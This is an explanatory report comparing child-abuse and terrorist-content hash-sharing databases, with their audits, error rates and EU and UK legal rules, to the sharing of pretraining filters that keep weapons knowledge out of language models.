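# Hash-sharing databases for abuse and terrorist content as precedents for sharing AI hazard filters

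## How hash lists and AI hazard filters work

In hash sharing, online platforms exchange short fingerprints of forbidden files, called hashes, instead of the files themselves. When a platform finds an abusive picture, it computes the picture's hash, which goes onto a common list. Other platforms compute the hash of each picture their users upload and check it against the list. Several bodies keep such lists for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), including the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for CSAM reports, and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that assesses and hashes CSAM. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, runs a similar database for terrorist propaganda.

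Language models acquire most of their knowledge during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from a very large body of text. Some of that text concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Developers can run a hazard filter over the text before training to keep this knowledge out of a model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) lists shared filters against weapons content among its priorities for biological and chemical security, and shared filters against CSAM in training data among its priorities for child safety.

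In both fields, building a detector requires the material it is meant to keep out of circulation. Someone must have an abuse image before anyone can hash it, and possessing the image may be a crime. Weapons-relevant text is often legal to own, but it carries an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information, because a correct recipe works for anyone who reads it. A detector is therefore safe to share only if the recipient cannot recover the material from it.

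### Two kinds of fingerprint

A hash is a short string or list of numbers that a program computes from a file. *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing* (Farid, 2021) describes the properties a good hash would have. The same file always yields the same hash, and the computation is efficient enough for billions of uploads a day. Different items yield different hashes, but a slightly altered copy of an item still matches it. Nobody can rebuild an item from its hash, which allows organisations to share hashes of illegal content. No kind of hash has all these properties, mainly because one that tolerates altered copies also wrongly matches more unrelated items.

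A cryptographic hash changes completely if one bit of the file changes, so it finds only exact copies. Farid runs the phrase "An Overview of Perceptual Hashing" through MD5, an old and still common cryptographic hash function, and gets a string of 32 characters that begins 7b2cc72c. Changing the first letter to lower case produces a string that begins 6df033f2, and the rest changes too. The similarity between two different hashes doesn't indicate how similar the files are. False matches, in which an unlisted item has the same hash as a listed one, almost never happen, but changing one pixel defeats the check. Facebook said it removed 1.5 million videos of the killings in the day after the 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. People had refilmed, edited and spliced the footage, and a cryptographic hash of the original would have missed all of those versions.

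A perceptual hash stays nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses a picture, so it can be used to find altered copies. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a paper from the British communications regulator Ofcom, explains the idea with a simple function. The example below is a version small enough to work out by hand.

One simple way to hash a picture is to turn it grey, divide it into a three-by-three grid, and record the average brightness of each square on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Suppose the three rows, from top to bottom, are 200, 190, 60; 180, 50, 40; and 170, 160, 30. The mean is 120. Each square brighter than the mean becomes a 1 and each darker square a 0, so the hash is 110100110. Adding 10 to every value brightens the picture and raises the mean to 130, but each square stays on the same side of the mean, so the hash stays the same. A cryptographic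 hash of the brightened file would bear no resemblance to the old one.

Other edits do change the hash. If someone pastes a pale logo over the top right square, raising its value from 60 to 200, the mean rises to about 136 and the third bit flips, giving 111100110. The two hashes now differ in one of nine bits. The match threshold is the most bits that can differ between two perceptual hashes for them to count as the same picture. The copy with the logo matches at a threshold of one but not at a threshold of zero.

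A looser threshold produces more false matches. Nine bits allow only 512 different hashes. If unrelated pictures were spread evenly across them, one picture in 512 would match a given listed hash by accident at a threshold of zero, and ten in 512, about 2 percent, at a threshold of one. A longer list increases accidental matches further, because a platform compares every upload with every entry. Some edits also change too many bits for any sensible threshold to catch, such as flipping the toy picture left to right, which changes six of its nine bits.

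Working systems use longer hashes and better measurements, but they face the same trade-off. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed for CSAM, measures the strength of the edges in each square, and PDQ, an open-source function from Meta, produces 256 bits. Farid considers even one false match in 10,000 untenable for a major platform. At that rate, a billion uploads would produce 100,000 false matches. Ofcom notes that a platform can set its threshold to suit the use. A platform searching for abuse images may accept more false alarms than one enforcing a rule against legal pornography.

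The toy hash also reveals something about the original picture. Arranged in its grid, 110100110 is a crude picture, bright down the left side and dark down the right. Farid likewise notes that a hash of 36 average colours amounts to a copy of the picture six pixels wide, though he judges that little in it is identifiable. Ofcom was more worried a year later. It cited researchers who had used a technique called hash inversion to reconstruct approximate pictures from hashes alone, and some of these were visibly similar to the originals.

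### The chain from finding to removal

Hash matching works only on known content, meaning items that someone has already found, judged and hashed. All other content counts as new, even if it obviously belongs in the category. Building the list and using it on platforms takes seven steps: find, verify, hash, distribute, match, review and act. The original file passes from one party to another during this process.

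A platform's own staff, a user who reports it, or a public hotline may be the first to find a file. At this point, the platform that hosts the file has the original. An assessor then verifies that the file belongs to the category. For CSAM, the assessor is often a body such as the IWF, whose analysts have to look at the picture, so that body now has the original too. *Understanding CSAM detection* (2026), an explainer from the Tech Coalition, an industry alliance against online child abuse, confirms that the databases also include material that platforms have identified themselves. In that case, the original may never leave the company. Whoever verified the file computes the hash, and nobody further down the chain needs the picture.

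The database operator distributes the hashes, usually under contract. Ofcom describes the common design as a joint database that many organisations may query but only a few trusted ones may edit. Platforms that join receive the hashes as a list of numbers, without the original images.

The platform then matches its users' uploads against the list. If a match is correct, the platform holds a copy of the forbidden file, but that copy came from its own user, not through the scheme. A reviewer can open the upload and judge whether it is abusive, but cannot compare it with the listed file, which is somewhere else or no longer exists. Ofcom warns that confirming the match may then be difficult or impossible. Some platforms skip the review for some matches. The platform then removes the file, may close the account, and reports the material to an authority such as NCMEC. A single report to NCMEC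 can consist of tens or hundreds of images and videos, according to Farid, so files are sent on again at this step, to a clearinghouse that exists to receive them.

Only a few organizations hold the originals, and a platform that has only the hashes cannot tell from the list whether it includes items that don't belong in the category. Ofcom also points out that a list is tied to its hash function. An operator who has deleted the originals cannot recompute the hashes with a better function and would probably have to rebuild the list from scratch. Keeping the originals avoids this, but it is costly and in some places illegal.

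### What a hazard filter does

A hazard filter removes weapons-relevant text from pretraining data. It usually consists of a list of terms, a classifier, or both. A classifier is a model that scores whether an item belongs to a category, and it can score items that nobody has examined before.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that combines a term list with a classifier. The team used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology, which another team had compiled as a fairly harmless stand-in for real weapons material. A program then searches every document in the pretraining data for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92 percent, stay in without further checks. The rest go to a classifier that O'Brien and colleagues trained on 198,184 labelled documents, and the filter removes any document that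 scores above a set threshold. Because the term search takes little computation and leaves the classifier little to read, they estimate that the classifier's work takes under 1 percent of the computation used to train the model.

Setting the score threshold requires a compromise similar to the one in hash matching. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a post from the AI company Anthropic, that when a filter is too strict, the model mainly loses some of its knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to the weapons material.

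Developers filter data before training because unwanted knowledge tends to come back when they try to correct a model afterward. Those corrections include training the model to refuse dangerous questions and trying "unlearning" methods that attack the knowledge directly. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, conclude from earlier work that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it, and O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently undo existing protections. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, likewise start from the observation that outsiders can rapidly reverse unlearning, whereas filtering holds up better. However, a filtered model can still use hazardous text that a user or a search tool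 supplies.

Companies already reuse their own filters. OpenAI filtered the training data of its open-weight model, *gpt-oss*, with the CBRN filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o, according to the *gpt-oss* model card. The main reasons to borrow a filter from another company are cost and expertise. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of more than $200,000 for making the stand-in documents and the tests that go with them. Chen and colleagues had no labelled examples with which to test their classifiers, so they generated some by asking weapons questions of a version of their own model without the usual refusals. A university group or a small firm may have neither the money nor such a model. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, also complained in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that the large companies disclose almost nothing about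 their pretraining, so outsiders cannot copy their methods.

It is less clear what a developer would share. The labelled examples are themselves hazardous, or close to it. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but withheld their filtered data "in an abundance of caution", even though they had worked only with stand-in material. A list of terms is compact but, unlike a list of hashes, readable by anyone. One detector that Chen and colleagues tried would be even worse to share, because it includes a "canary" model that specialises in weapons. They trained the canary on harmful CBRN text and flagged any document that it predicted much more easily than an ordinary model did.

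### Finding an item and finding a meaning

The main difference between the two tools is that hashes are used to detect particular items, while classifiers are used to detect meaning. Ofcom illustrates the limits of hashing with photographs of hamburgers. Two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, but two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may well match, because hashing compares whole images without regard to what they depict.

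Hashes miss more in text than in images because the same information can be worded in many ways. "The bridge opened to traffic in June" and "Cars began crossing the new span that month" report the same event but share only one word, so no fingerprint of the first would match the second. A developer could use a list of hashed weapons documents to delete copies of them from the training data, but the procedures they describe would remain in any textbook, translated patent or forum post that explained them in different words. Copies are a large part of the problem with abuse images because each one harms the person in it again, while weapons knowledge is dangerous in any wording.

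A language model can learn a capability from short passages within documents. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from occasional snippets in its English training pages. They propose filtering individual tokens, the word fragments that a model reads, because filtering whole documents discards a good deal of harmless text to remove a short dangerous passage.

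Unlike hashing, a classifier can handle paraphrases and new content, but somebody has to define the category first. The definition of CSAM is comparatively firm. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that whether a piece of training data is harmful depends on context. A paper on viral genetics may be equally useful to a vaccine laboratory and a weapons programme. O'Brien and colleagues avoided the question by using an existing test of dual-use biology as their target, which is reasonable for an experiment but would not be enough for an industry standard.

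The evidence on hash sharing and filters concerns leakage, coverage, accuracy, who controls the list, and the consequences of an error.

Leakage is whatever a recipient can recover from the detector. For a classifier, this includes the ability to gather hazardous text from a large collection instead of removing it, which a hash list hardly allows. Coverage is the share of forbidden material that the detector catches. Hash matching misses all new material, so companies also use classifiers, as the Tech Coalition explains.

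A hash list can produce errors by matching the wrong file or by including a file that should not be listed. Better matching reduces only the first kind of error. The second depends on the people who judge the files, so it matters who may add entries and who can check them. This control matters more for classifiers. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) contrasts keyword filters, which are better suited to removing specific facts or events, with model-based filters, which can also remove abstract concepts and viewpoints. A developer who adopted someone else's classifier would also adopt the judgements built into it, probably without being able to see them.

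Hash lists and AI hazard filters differ most in the consequences of their errors. A false match on a hash list can send a report about an innocent person to the authorities. A filter that wrongly deletes one biology paper from hundreds of millions of documents harms no particular person, though many such deletions weaken the model. Missed items, however, matter more for an AI filter than for a hash list. An abuse image that a platform misses adds one more copy online, whereas Rathi and Radford warn that a capable model might learn from just a few mislabelled examples.

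## Operating records and audits of the child-abuse hash lists

By the late 2000s, NCMEC's analysts kept seeing the same abuse pictures, often in slightly altered copies that a cryptographic hash could not match. In 2009 Microsoft and Hany Farid, then a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, built PhotoDNA with NCMEC to match such copies, and Microsoft donated it to NCMEC.

PhotoDNA works on the same principle as the three-by-three example, with finer measurements. The program turns a picture grey, shrinks it to a standard size and lays a six-by-six grid over it. In each square it measures how strongly the brightness rises and how strongly it falls, both from side to side and from top to bottom. The hash is the resulting 144 numbers, four for each of the 36 squares. To compare two pictures, a platform adds up the differences between their numbers and counts a match if the total is below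 the match threshold. Resizing or recompressing a picture hardly changes the numbers, because the edges stay in the same squares. Cropping changes them more, because it moves the edges into other squares, and outside researchers have since measured this effect.

Microsoft licenses PhotoDNA free of charge to organisations that it approves, including online platforms, police forces, and charities such as the IWF. Since 2015 it has also run a cloud service, so a small company can send pictures to Microsoft for checking instead of running the software itself. Microsoft has never published the full method, partly to avoid helping offenders defeat it. A company that wants to use PhotoDNA hashes therefore needs permission from both Microsoft and the body that keeps the list.

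### How an item gets onto a list

Most of the material NCMEC receives comes from companies, which US law requires to report suspected CSAM on their services to its CyberTipline once they become aware of it. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, companies sent 29.4 million images and 26.3 million videos that year. Analysts labelled 14.6 million files, recording what each showed and the child's estimated age range. NCMEC's systems recognise a labelled file if it comes in again, so staff don't have to look at it twice.

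Analysts review an image or video at least three times to confirm that it is CSAM before NCMEC adds its hash to the shared list. At the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. Use of the list is voluntary, and far more companies, over 2,000, have registered to send reports.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) gathers much of its material itself, by searching the web and taking reports from the public, the police and companies. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, analysts assessed 451,210 reports and confirmed 311,610 as containing or leading to CSAM, rejecting about three in ten. This is one reason a list cannot simply collect whatever people report.

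A human assessor views every picture and video that the IWF's analysts find and grades it under the categories that English courts use for sentencing. Category A covers penetration, bestiality and sadism, Category B covers other sexual activity, and Category C covers remaining indecent images, such as sexual posing. A separate quality assurance team checks the grades. The assessor also records details of what the picture shows, so that the IWF can match its hashes to the laws of several countries and to an Interpol standard for material that is illegal in all Interpol member states.

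The Internet Watch Foundation assessed 514,831 images and videos in 2025, according to its *All-time hash data*. Of these, 317,101 were new and went onto its hash list. Staff reviewed the rest again to check them or add detail. The list held 3,224,085 hashes at the end of the year, and 54 member companies subscribed to it.

The IWF and NCMEC lists differ slightly in what they cover, even though CSAM is one of the most clearly defined categories in content moderation. The IWF's total includes 8,988 items of "prohibited imagery", the term in British law for drawings, cartoons and other non-photographic pictures of child sexual abuse. The audit described below found that some items of this kind fall outside the US federal definition, and NCMEC removed five of them from its own list. An item can therefore belong on one list but not the other.

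### Where reviewers find it hard to agree

Abuse of a small child is usually obvious. The difficult cases are close-up or obscured pictures and pictures of older teenagers, whose age an assessor can't reliably judge by eye. The Internet Watch Foundation reports that its analysts easily find sexual images of 16- and 17-year-olds but must be certain that the person is under 18 before they ask for removal. They often rely on the Child Abuse Image Database, a British police system that records identified victims. If the police know a victim's date of birth, the assessor doesn't need to guess. The IWF estimates that one such piece of information can lead an analyst to remove hundreds of web addresses showing the same victim.

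The consistency of a list in these cases therefore depends partly on information that isn't in the picture. Two equally trained analysts could judge the same image differently if only one had access to the police record. A cautious body may also wrongly leave out many real images of older teenagers whom nobody has identified.

Repeated review catches slips but doesn't show how consistent the judgements are. NCMEC requires three reviews, but it doesn't say in its accounts of the process whether the second and third reviewers know the first one's decision. If they do, their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent judgements would be. The IWF describes its quality checks but doesn't report how often the checkers change a grade. Measuring consistency would require having several analysts independently judge the same mixed set of items, including a good number of borderline ones, and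 counting their disagreements.

### Who may hold the originals

Possessing CSAM is a crime in the United States and Britain, with narrow exceptions. NCMEC can hold the files because US law makes it the recipient of companies' reports. The IWF's analysts work under an agreement between police and prosecutors that protects people who handle such images to prevent or detect crime. A platform may keep what it finds on its own service for a limited time. Current EU rules for messaging services set the limit at 12 months after the provider identifies the material, though the provider may make a hash from it first.

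NCMEC also runs Take It Down, a service for people worried about a nude or sexual picture taken of them before they were 18. The person's own phone or computer calculates the hash, and only the hash goes to NCMEC, which passes it to participating platforms. NCMEC received more than 130,000 submissions in 2025, covering over 273,000 images and videos. Because NCMEC never receives the pictures, no analyst has checked the entries on this list. A platform that finds a match has to look at the picture and decide whether it breaks the rules.

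### Exchanging lists and converting hashes

Since December 2019, companies have been able to get the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF)'s PhotoDNA hashes through NCMEC's platform. *Landmark data sharing agreement to help safeguard victims of sexual abuse imagery* (IWF, 2019) put the combined total at more than 3.5 million hashes, with just over 420,000 from the IWF. The IWF still supplies hashes in other formats only to its own members. It also adds its hashes to the British police database, where they help investigators, and receives police images that its staff grade before adding them to the list.

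An exchange like this works only if both sides use the same kind of hash. PhotoDNA was the common format for still images, but video had none. Google and Meta each used their own video hashes, and a database could not convert one kind into the other because a hash does not contain enough information about the video to calculate a different hash.

In March 2022, the Tech Coalition started a project with NCMEC, Meta and Google to get around this. The existing hashes could not be converted, so NCMEC and Thorn, a US charity that builds child-protection software, rehashed more than 220,000 known abuse videos in the formats that Google's and Meta's systems could read. The Tech Coalition's *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM* reports that over 435,000 videos were hashed in 2025, including a backlog from earlier years, and more than 784,000 since the project began. Any company that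 adopts one of the supported formats can now use NCMEC's video hashes.

The project supports Ofcom's warning about deleting originals. NCMEC was legally allowed to keep the files, so the partners could recompute the hashes for everyone else without sending any videos to Google or Meta.

### The 2023 audit of NCMEC's list

Until 2023, companies that used a hash list had to trust whoever compiled it. That year NCMEC invited bids for an independent review of its list and chose Concentrix, a company that moderates content for large corporations. NCMEC describes the audit as the first of any CSAM hash list.

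Concentrix (2024) described its method and results in a letter to NCMEC. The list then held 325,885 unique videos and 213,037 unique images, 538,922 items in all. The auditors had to say whether they agreed with NCMEC that each item met the federal definition of child pornography, the statutory term for CSAM. Every item had two separate reviews. Nine moderators did the work between 16 October and 8 December 2023 at NCMEC's secure facility in Rochester, New York. They had passed background checks, including a fingerprint check by NCMEC. NCMEC trained them to use its review system and, according to Concentrix, gave no direction once the audit began.

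The moderators confirmed 99.99 percent of the items. They recorded 59 exceptions:

- 50 images or videos did not meet the federal definition.
- 5 were cartoons or anime that showed sexual exploitation of a child but did not meet the definition.
- 2 videos were damaged and would not play.
- 2 items showed sexual content, but the moderators could not tell whether the person was a child or an adult.

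NCMEC told Concentrix that it had removed all 59 items within five business days. They made up about one in 9,100 of the 538,922 items, which slightly overstates the rate of proven errors because a damaged video may have shown exactly what NCMEC had recorded.

This is strong evidence about wrong listings, meaning items that don't belong on the list. It refutes the suspicion that NCMEC's list contained large amounts of legal material in late 2023. There is also no sampling error, because the moderators looked at everything.

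The pace of review is the most striking of the method's remaining weaknesses. Two reviews of each item come to 1,077,844 reviews, or about 3,000 per person per day for nine moderators over eight working weeks. Concentrix states that moderators spent 40 to 65 percent of the working week reviewing. With an eight-hour day, that is roughly four to six seconds per review, although 60 percent of the items were videos. This may be enough time when the abuse is obvious, but it is very little for deciding whether someone is 17 or 19. Concentrix does not explain how much of each video its staff watched.

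The moderators also knew that almost everything in front of them was supposed to be CSAM, and reviewers who expect to agree tend to agree. Someone who pressed "agree" every time would have scored 99.99 percent. The usual safeguard is to mix in control items that don't belong and check that reviewers reject them, but Concentrix mentions no such controls. It also doesn't report how often its two reviewers disagreed, the most useful number for judging consistency. The moderators did find 59 exceptions, so they were not agreeing automatically.

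Concentrix was independent of NCMEC, though not in every respect. It donated the work, which NCMEC's *Helping Child Survivors* (2024) values at $300,000, and its staff used NCMEC's review system, technology and protocols. That valuation comes to about 56 cents per item, a small sum for the evidence the audit produced.

The result also applies only to the list as it was in 2023. The video project has since hashed more than 784,000 videos, and Concentrix reviewed fewer than 326,000, so at least 458,000 of them, more than half, cannot have been in the audit. The audit did not cover the IWF's list either. NCMEC's total of 12.1 million hashes at the end of 2025 cannot be used to calculate what share of items the audit covered, because one file can have several hashes in different formats.

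Most importantly, Concentrix examined only the entries on the list, not what happened when companies used it. Even a list with no wrong entries could produce false matches every day. The moderators never saw users' uploads, so their work can't show how often false matches happen. It also can't show how much abuse material was missed, either because the hash failed to match an altered copy or because nobody had listed the image.

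The share of wrong entries in a hash list doesn't show what share of users they affect, because some pictures circulate far more than others. NCMEC reports that images of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in the files it has received over 20 years. A wrong entry for an obscure picture might never produce a match, but one for a popular legal picture could flag thousands of people.

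### What the European reviews could establish

Platforms learn of some false matches because their staff review some of what the software flags and their users complain. The EU has tried to collect figures on these errors. Its privacy rules for electronic communications have covered messaging and webmail services since December 2020, and without an exemption they would bar providers from scanning private messages. In 2021 the EU passed a temporary exemption for CSAM detection, on condition that providers report their numbers and rates of errors. The European Commission reviewed the results in its *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2023) and in a second report under the same title (2025).

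The reviews did not settle the question of accuracy. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament and a leading campaigner against scanning, quotes a statement in the second review that "available data are insufficient" to judge whether the scanning is proportionate. He also argues in *Chat control evaluation report* that the Commission could not connect the scanning to convictions and that the detection tools have significant error rates. Insufficient data does not show whether scanning works.

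Reported error rates are hard to interpret because companies can calculate them in different ways. Suppose a messaging service scans 100 million pictures and flags 10,000. Its staff review 1,000 of the flagged pictures and find that 5 are innocent, which suggests about 50 innocent pictures among all 10,000. The company could report an error rate of 0.5 percent, the share of flags that were wrong. It could also divide the 50 by the 100 million pictures scanned and report 0.00005 percent. If it counted only flags that users successfully appealed, and there were two, the rate would be 0.02 percent of flags. A regulator who received a different one of these rates from each of three companies could not tell which company was the most accurate, and none of the three measures how much abuse material went undetected.

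The scientists who object to scanning are mostly concerned with these errors in matching and detection. In 2026, more than 800 scientists and researchers signed an open letter to the European Parliament arguing that current tools cannot reliably detect known or new CSAM across hundreds of millions of users. They expect many false alarms and many misses, according to Help Net Security's *EU Parliament backs extension of CSAM detection rules until 2027* (2026). The Concentrix audit showed that the list was clean, but this does not resolve their objection, which is about what happens once a company uses the list.

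### The legal basis in the European Union

The exemption lapsed on 3 April 2026. Parliament had first backed an extension that limited scanning to known material and items flagged by users or trusted organisations, but it rejected the proposal on 26 March by 311 votes to 228, according to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Snapchat announced that they would continue scanning, according to The Star's *EU warns urgent to patch legal gap on online child sex abuse* (2026).

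The gap lasted until the summer. CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026) reports that Parliament adopted amendments on 9 July, that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, approved them on 23 July, and that the exemption now runs until 3 April 2028. Scanning remains voluntary, and the exemption does not cover services with end-to-end encryption, which prevents the provider from reading messages.

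The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) requires a person to confirm material that nobody has previously identified as CSAM before a provider reports it. It contains no such requirement for known material, so a provider can report a hash match to the police or to a body like NCMEC without anyone at the company looking at the picture. Providers must give users a way to complain and must correct mistakes promptly. But when nobody reviews a match, the first protection against a mistake is the quality of the hash list and the hash function.

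Providers must again publish the numbers and ratios of false positives for each technology they use, on a standard form that the Commission will draw up. A good form could make the ratios comparable by setting a common denominator. It would still leave out material the technologies miss, because the law does not require providers to estimate it.

The legislators also describe a hash as a "non-reconvertible digital signature". That is a fair description of a cryptographic hash but too strong for perceptual hashes, because researchers have reconstructed approximate pictures from them.

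A permanent law has been under negotiation since 2022. The Commission wanted authorities to be able to order providers to scan, but the Council's position leaves out such orders. According to Mondaq's *Chat Control*, negotiators had not settled whether detection should be mandatory or voluntary ahead of a sixth round of talks due on 29 September 2026.

### Ofcom's hash-matching duties

Britain has gone further towards making hash matching compulsory. Since 17 March 2025, the Online Safety Act 2023 has required platforms to act against illegal content, a duty Ofcom enforces. According to Ofcom's *File-storage and file-sharing*, its codes of practice recommend perceptual hash matching for certain services, including file-storage and file-sharing services. Companies may meet their duties in other ways, but following the codes is the safe course.

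Ofcom began with file-sharing services, which offenders use to distribute CSAM in bulk. In October 2025, it reported that two services, 1Fichier and Gofile, had installed perceptual hash matching after it raised concerns, and it closed both cases without a penalty. Later, two services under investigation redirected their users to another site, Pixeldrain. Ofcom pursued that site too, and its provider adopted hash matching, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom updates enforcement programme on CSAM risks in file-sharing services*. These cases are good evidence that a regulator can get reluctant companies to use hash lists. They also suggest that users can easily move to a service that doesn't use them, which limits what any one company's matching can achieve.

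On 16 November 2026, Ofcom announced stronger measures, which it expects to take effect from early 2027 if the UK Parliament approves them. More services, including pornography sites, would have to match uploads against hashes of known CSAM. Some would also have to use automated tools to look for previously unknown material, and services would have to ban users who generate, upload or share CSAM. Oliver Griffiths, Ofcom's online safety director, told reporters that the regulator was "not satisfied that enough is being done", according to CNA's *UK regulator orders tougher action on child abuse material*.

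Ofcom may require certain services to use particular technologies and plans to consult on this in 2027, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material*. Errors in a required tool would then be a public matter, because they would spread across the industry instead of affecting only one company's users. The change also extends British rules beyond hash lists. Tools that detect unknown material are classifiers, and an audit of a hash list provides no evidence of their accuracy.

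### New material and the level of abuse

NCMEC's figures give some idea of how much hash lists can catch. Of the 29.4 million images that companies reported in 2025, 13.9 million were unique, as were 28 percent of the videos. The rest were repeats, which hash matching is best at detecting. A unique file isn't necessarily new and may have been on a list for years.

However, these shares come from what companies reported, and many companies look for CSAM mainly by matching hashes. A company that uses only hashes will report known pictures and miss new ones, so its reports will make it seem that most abuse material is known. The true share of new material on platforms could be much higher, and it can't be calculated from the reports. The IWF's record does at least show that new images keep coming, since the 317,101 items it added in 2025 made up about a tenth of everything it had listed since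 2015.

The totals are an even worse guide to whether children are suffering less abuse. NCMEC received 36 million reports in 2023 and 21.3 million in 2025, a fall of about 40 percent, but the number of reports depends on what companies look for, what they can see despite encryption and how they group what they find. Five companies sent more than three quarters of the 2025 reports. More than 1.1 million came from Amazon's AI services, which had checked data collected for training AI models. NCMEC could do little with these because they contained no information that would help find an offender or a victim.

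Changes in the law also affect the number of reports. Reports of child sex trafficking rose 323 percent in 2025, and NCMEC attributes much of the rise to a 2024 act that required companies to report it for the first time. A new list, a better hash function or a stricter regulator would likewise produce more matches even if the amount of abuse stayed the same.

Removing copies matters to victims, whatever happens to the rate of new abuse. In interviews published by NCMEC, survivors describe years of fear that someone who has seen the pictures will recognise them in the street. But nobody has a count of the copies still in circulation. Platforms can count the copies they remove, but not those that their hashes miss or that people move to services where nobody scans.

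## Operating record and outside reviews of the terrorist-content database

In December 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced that they would share hashes of the most extreme terrorist images and videos they had removed from their services. Supporters of Islamic State were posting the same propaganda on many sites at once, so each company kept finding and judging files that another had already dealt with. European governments were also pressing the companies to act faster. In 2017 the four founded GIFCT to formalize this and their other joint work against terrorism.

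GIFCT began as a consortium whose members managed the database themselves. After the Christchurch attacks of March 2019, the founders wanted something stronger, and GIFCT started operating as an independent organisation in 2020. The handover of the database took longer. GIFCT (2022) reported that its own staff had finished taking over management and oversight, so the companies that contributed and used the hashes had also run the database for about five years.

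Under the new arrangement, GIFCT still leaves companies to decide which files belong on its list, whereas NCMEC's analysts review each CSAM file and make that decision.

### Adding a hash and acting on a match

When a company's staff judge that an image or video found on its own service is terrorist or violent extremist material, the company computes the item's hash. If the item meets GIFCT's inclusion rules, which GIFCT calls its taxonomy, the hash goes into the database with labels for the type of content and any terrorist group behind it. The company does not share the file itself or the details of the user who posted it. According to GIFCT, the database takes both cryptographic and perceptual hashes, including Meta's PDQ for images and a related function, TMK, for video.

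GIFCT's staff can also create hashes, but GIFCT does not store the files its members hash. So usually only the contributing company has judged the content behind an entry, compared with three reviews at NCMEC.

When a user uploads the same video to another member's service, that service computes a hash, finds it in the database and flags the upload. Under the procedure in GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report*, a person then reviews the upload and the company decides what to do under its own rules, so a database entry does not by itself remove anything from another company's service.

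One reason is that members have different rules. A file-storage service may forbid material that a video site allows with a warning. Another is that terrorist footage has legitimate uses, unlike abuse images. A broadcaster may show ten seconds of an Islamic State video in a news report, and a perceptual hash may well match that clip to the original. A reviewer can learn from the match where the footage came from, but not why someone posted it.

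GIFCT also says that it does not dictate how members use the hashes, so a member could program its system to delete every match without the human review that GIFCT expects under its procedure. GIFCT's 2025 report does not give the number of matches, resulting removals or successful appeals, so outsiders can't tell how often a person decides whether to remove a match.

Only GIFCT and members that have signed an information-sharing agreement can use the database, and they must follow a code of conduct. Not every member takes part. At the end of 2025, GIFCT had 39 members and named 23 companies and services that were connected or connecting to the database. The 23 include both some parent companies and their products, such as Meta, Facebook and Instagram.

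### From a sanctions list to types of behaviour

Countries have never agreed on a legal definition of terrorism. One government may call a group terrorist while another considers it a resistance movement, and some governments apply the word to peaceful opponents. Even when countries agree that an attack was terrorism, their laws treat material about it differently. New Zealand banned the Christchurch attacker's manifesto within days, while Americans can legally own and read it. By contrast, whether a picture is CSAM is mostly a question of fact.

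At first, the companies hashed only images and videos from groups on the UN Security Council's sanctions list for al-Qaida and Islamic State, known as the 1267 list after the resolution behind it. This meant they did not have to decide for themselves who was a terrorist. It also made reviewing easier, because propaganda videos often carry the logo of the group that made them.

The database relied on the UN sanctions list and took on its weaknesses. States put groups on sanctions lists for political reasons, and according to Just Security, a law and policy site, the UN special rapporteur on counterterrorism found that the lists often lack sufficient due process. The Security Council has never listed Hamas, for example, though the United States and the European Union have. Culliford (2021), in *Facebook and tech giants to target manifestos, militias in database*, noted that because of the UN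 list, the database consisted largely of material from Islamist groups.

The UN list also did not cover unaffiliated attackers. On 15 March 2019 a white supremacist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. He belonged to no organisation on the list, so his video did not qualify for the database. The companies created a separate label for it that day, and later in 2019 GIFCT extended its rules to cover attackers who livestream or record their violence.

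Under GIFCT's current procedure for such events, staff watch for attacks with an online element, and the Operating Board, the company representatives who govern GIFCT, must formally approve a new incident label before members can share hashes under it. GIFCT had activated its incident procedures 35 times by the end of 2025, counting Christchurch, but only 13 of those events led to a label. For most of the others, it alerted members and shared information with them. It did this for the Hamas attack on Israel of 7 October 2023, which did not lead to a label although the attackers filmed much of it.

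The rules still excluded the manifesto that the Christchurch attacker had published. GIFCT's *Call for Proposals* (2021) explained that the organisation had kept the database narrow because sharing hashes was sensitive and members had no agreed way to classify other material, and it asked outside experts for proposals. *A Taxonomy for the Classification of Post-Organisational Violent Extremist & Terrorist Content* (Davey, Comerford and colleagues, 2022) offered a scheme for material that comes from no particular group. *A Practical Taxonomy for Online Terrorist Content* (Braniff, Feldman and colleagues, 2021) presented a grid of types of terrorist content against the functions of the platforms where people post it.

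In July 2021, GIFCT decided to expand the database to include attackers' manifestos, PDF publications with a terrorist group's branding, and web addresses where terrorist material is available. GIFCT (2021) described manifestos as only one example of the harmful material the database had to evolve to address. ASIS International's *Tech Counterterrorism Organization Expands Focus to Include Ethnonationalists, Domestic Extremists* points out that under the earlier rules, members could not have hashed the manifestos of the Christchurch attacker or of Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011.

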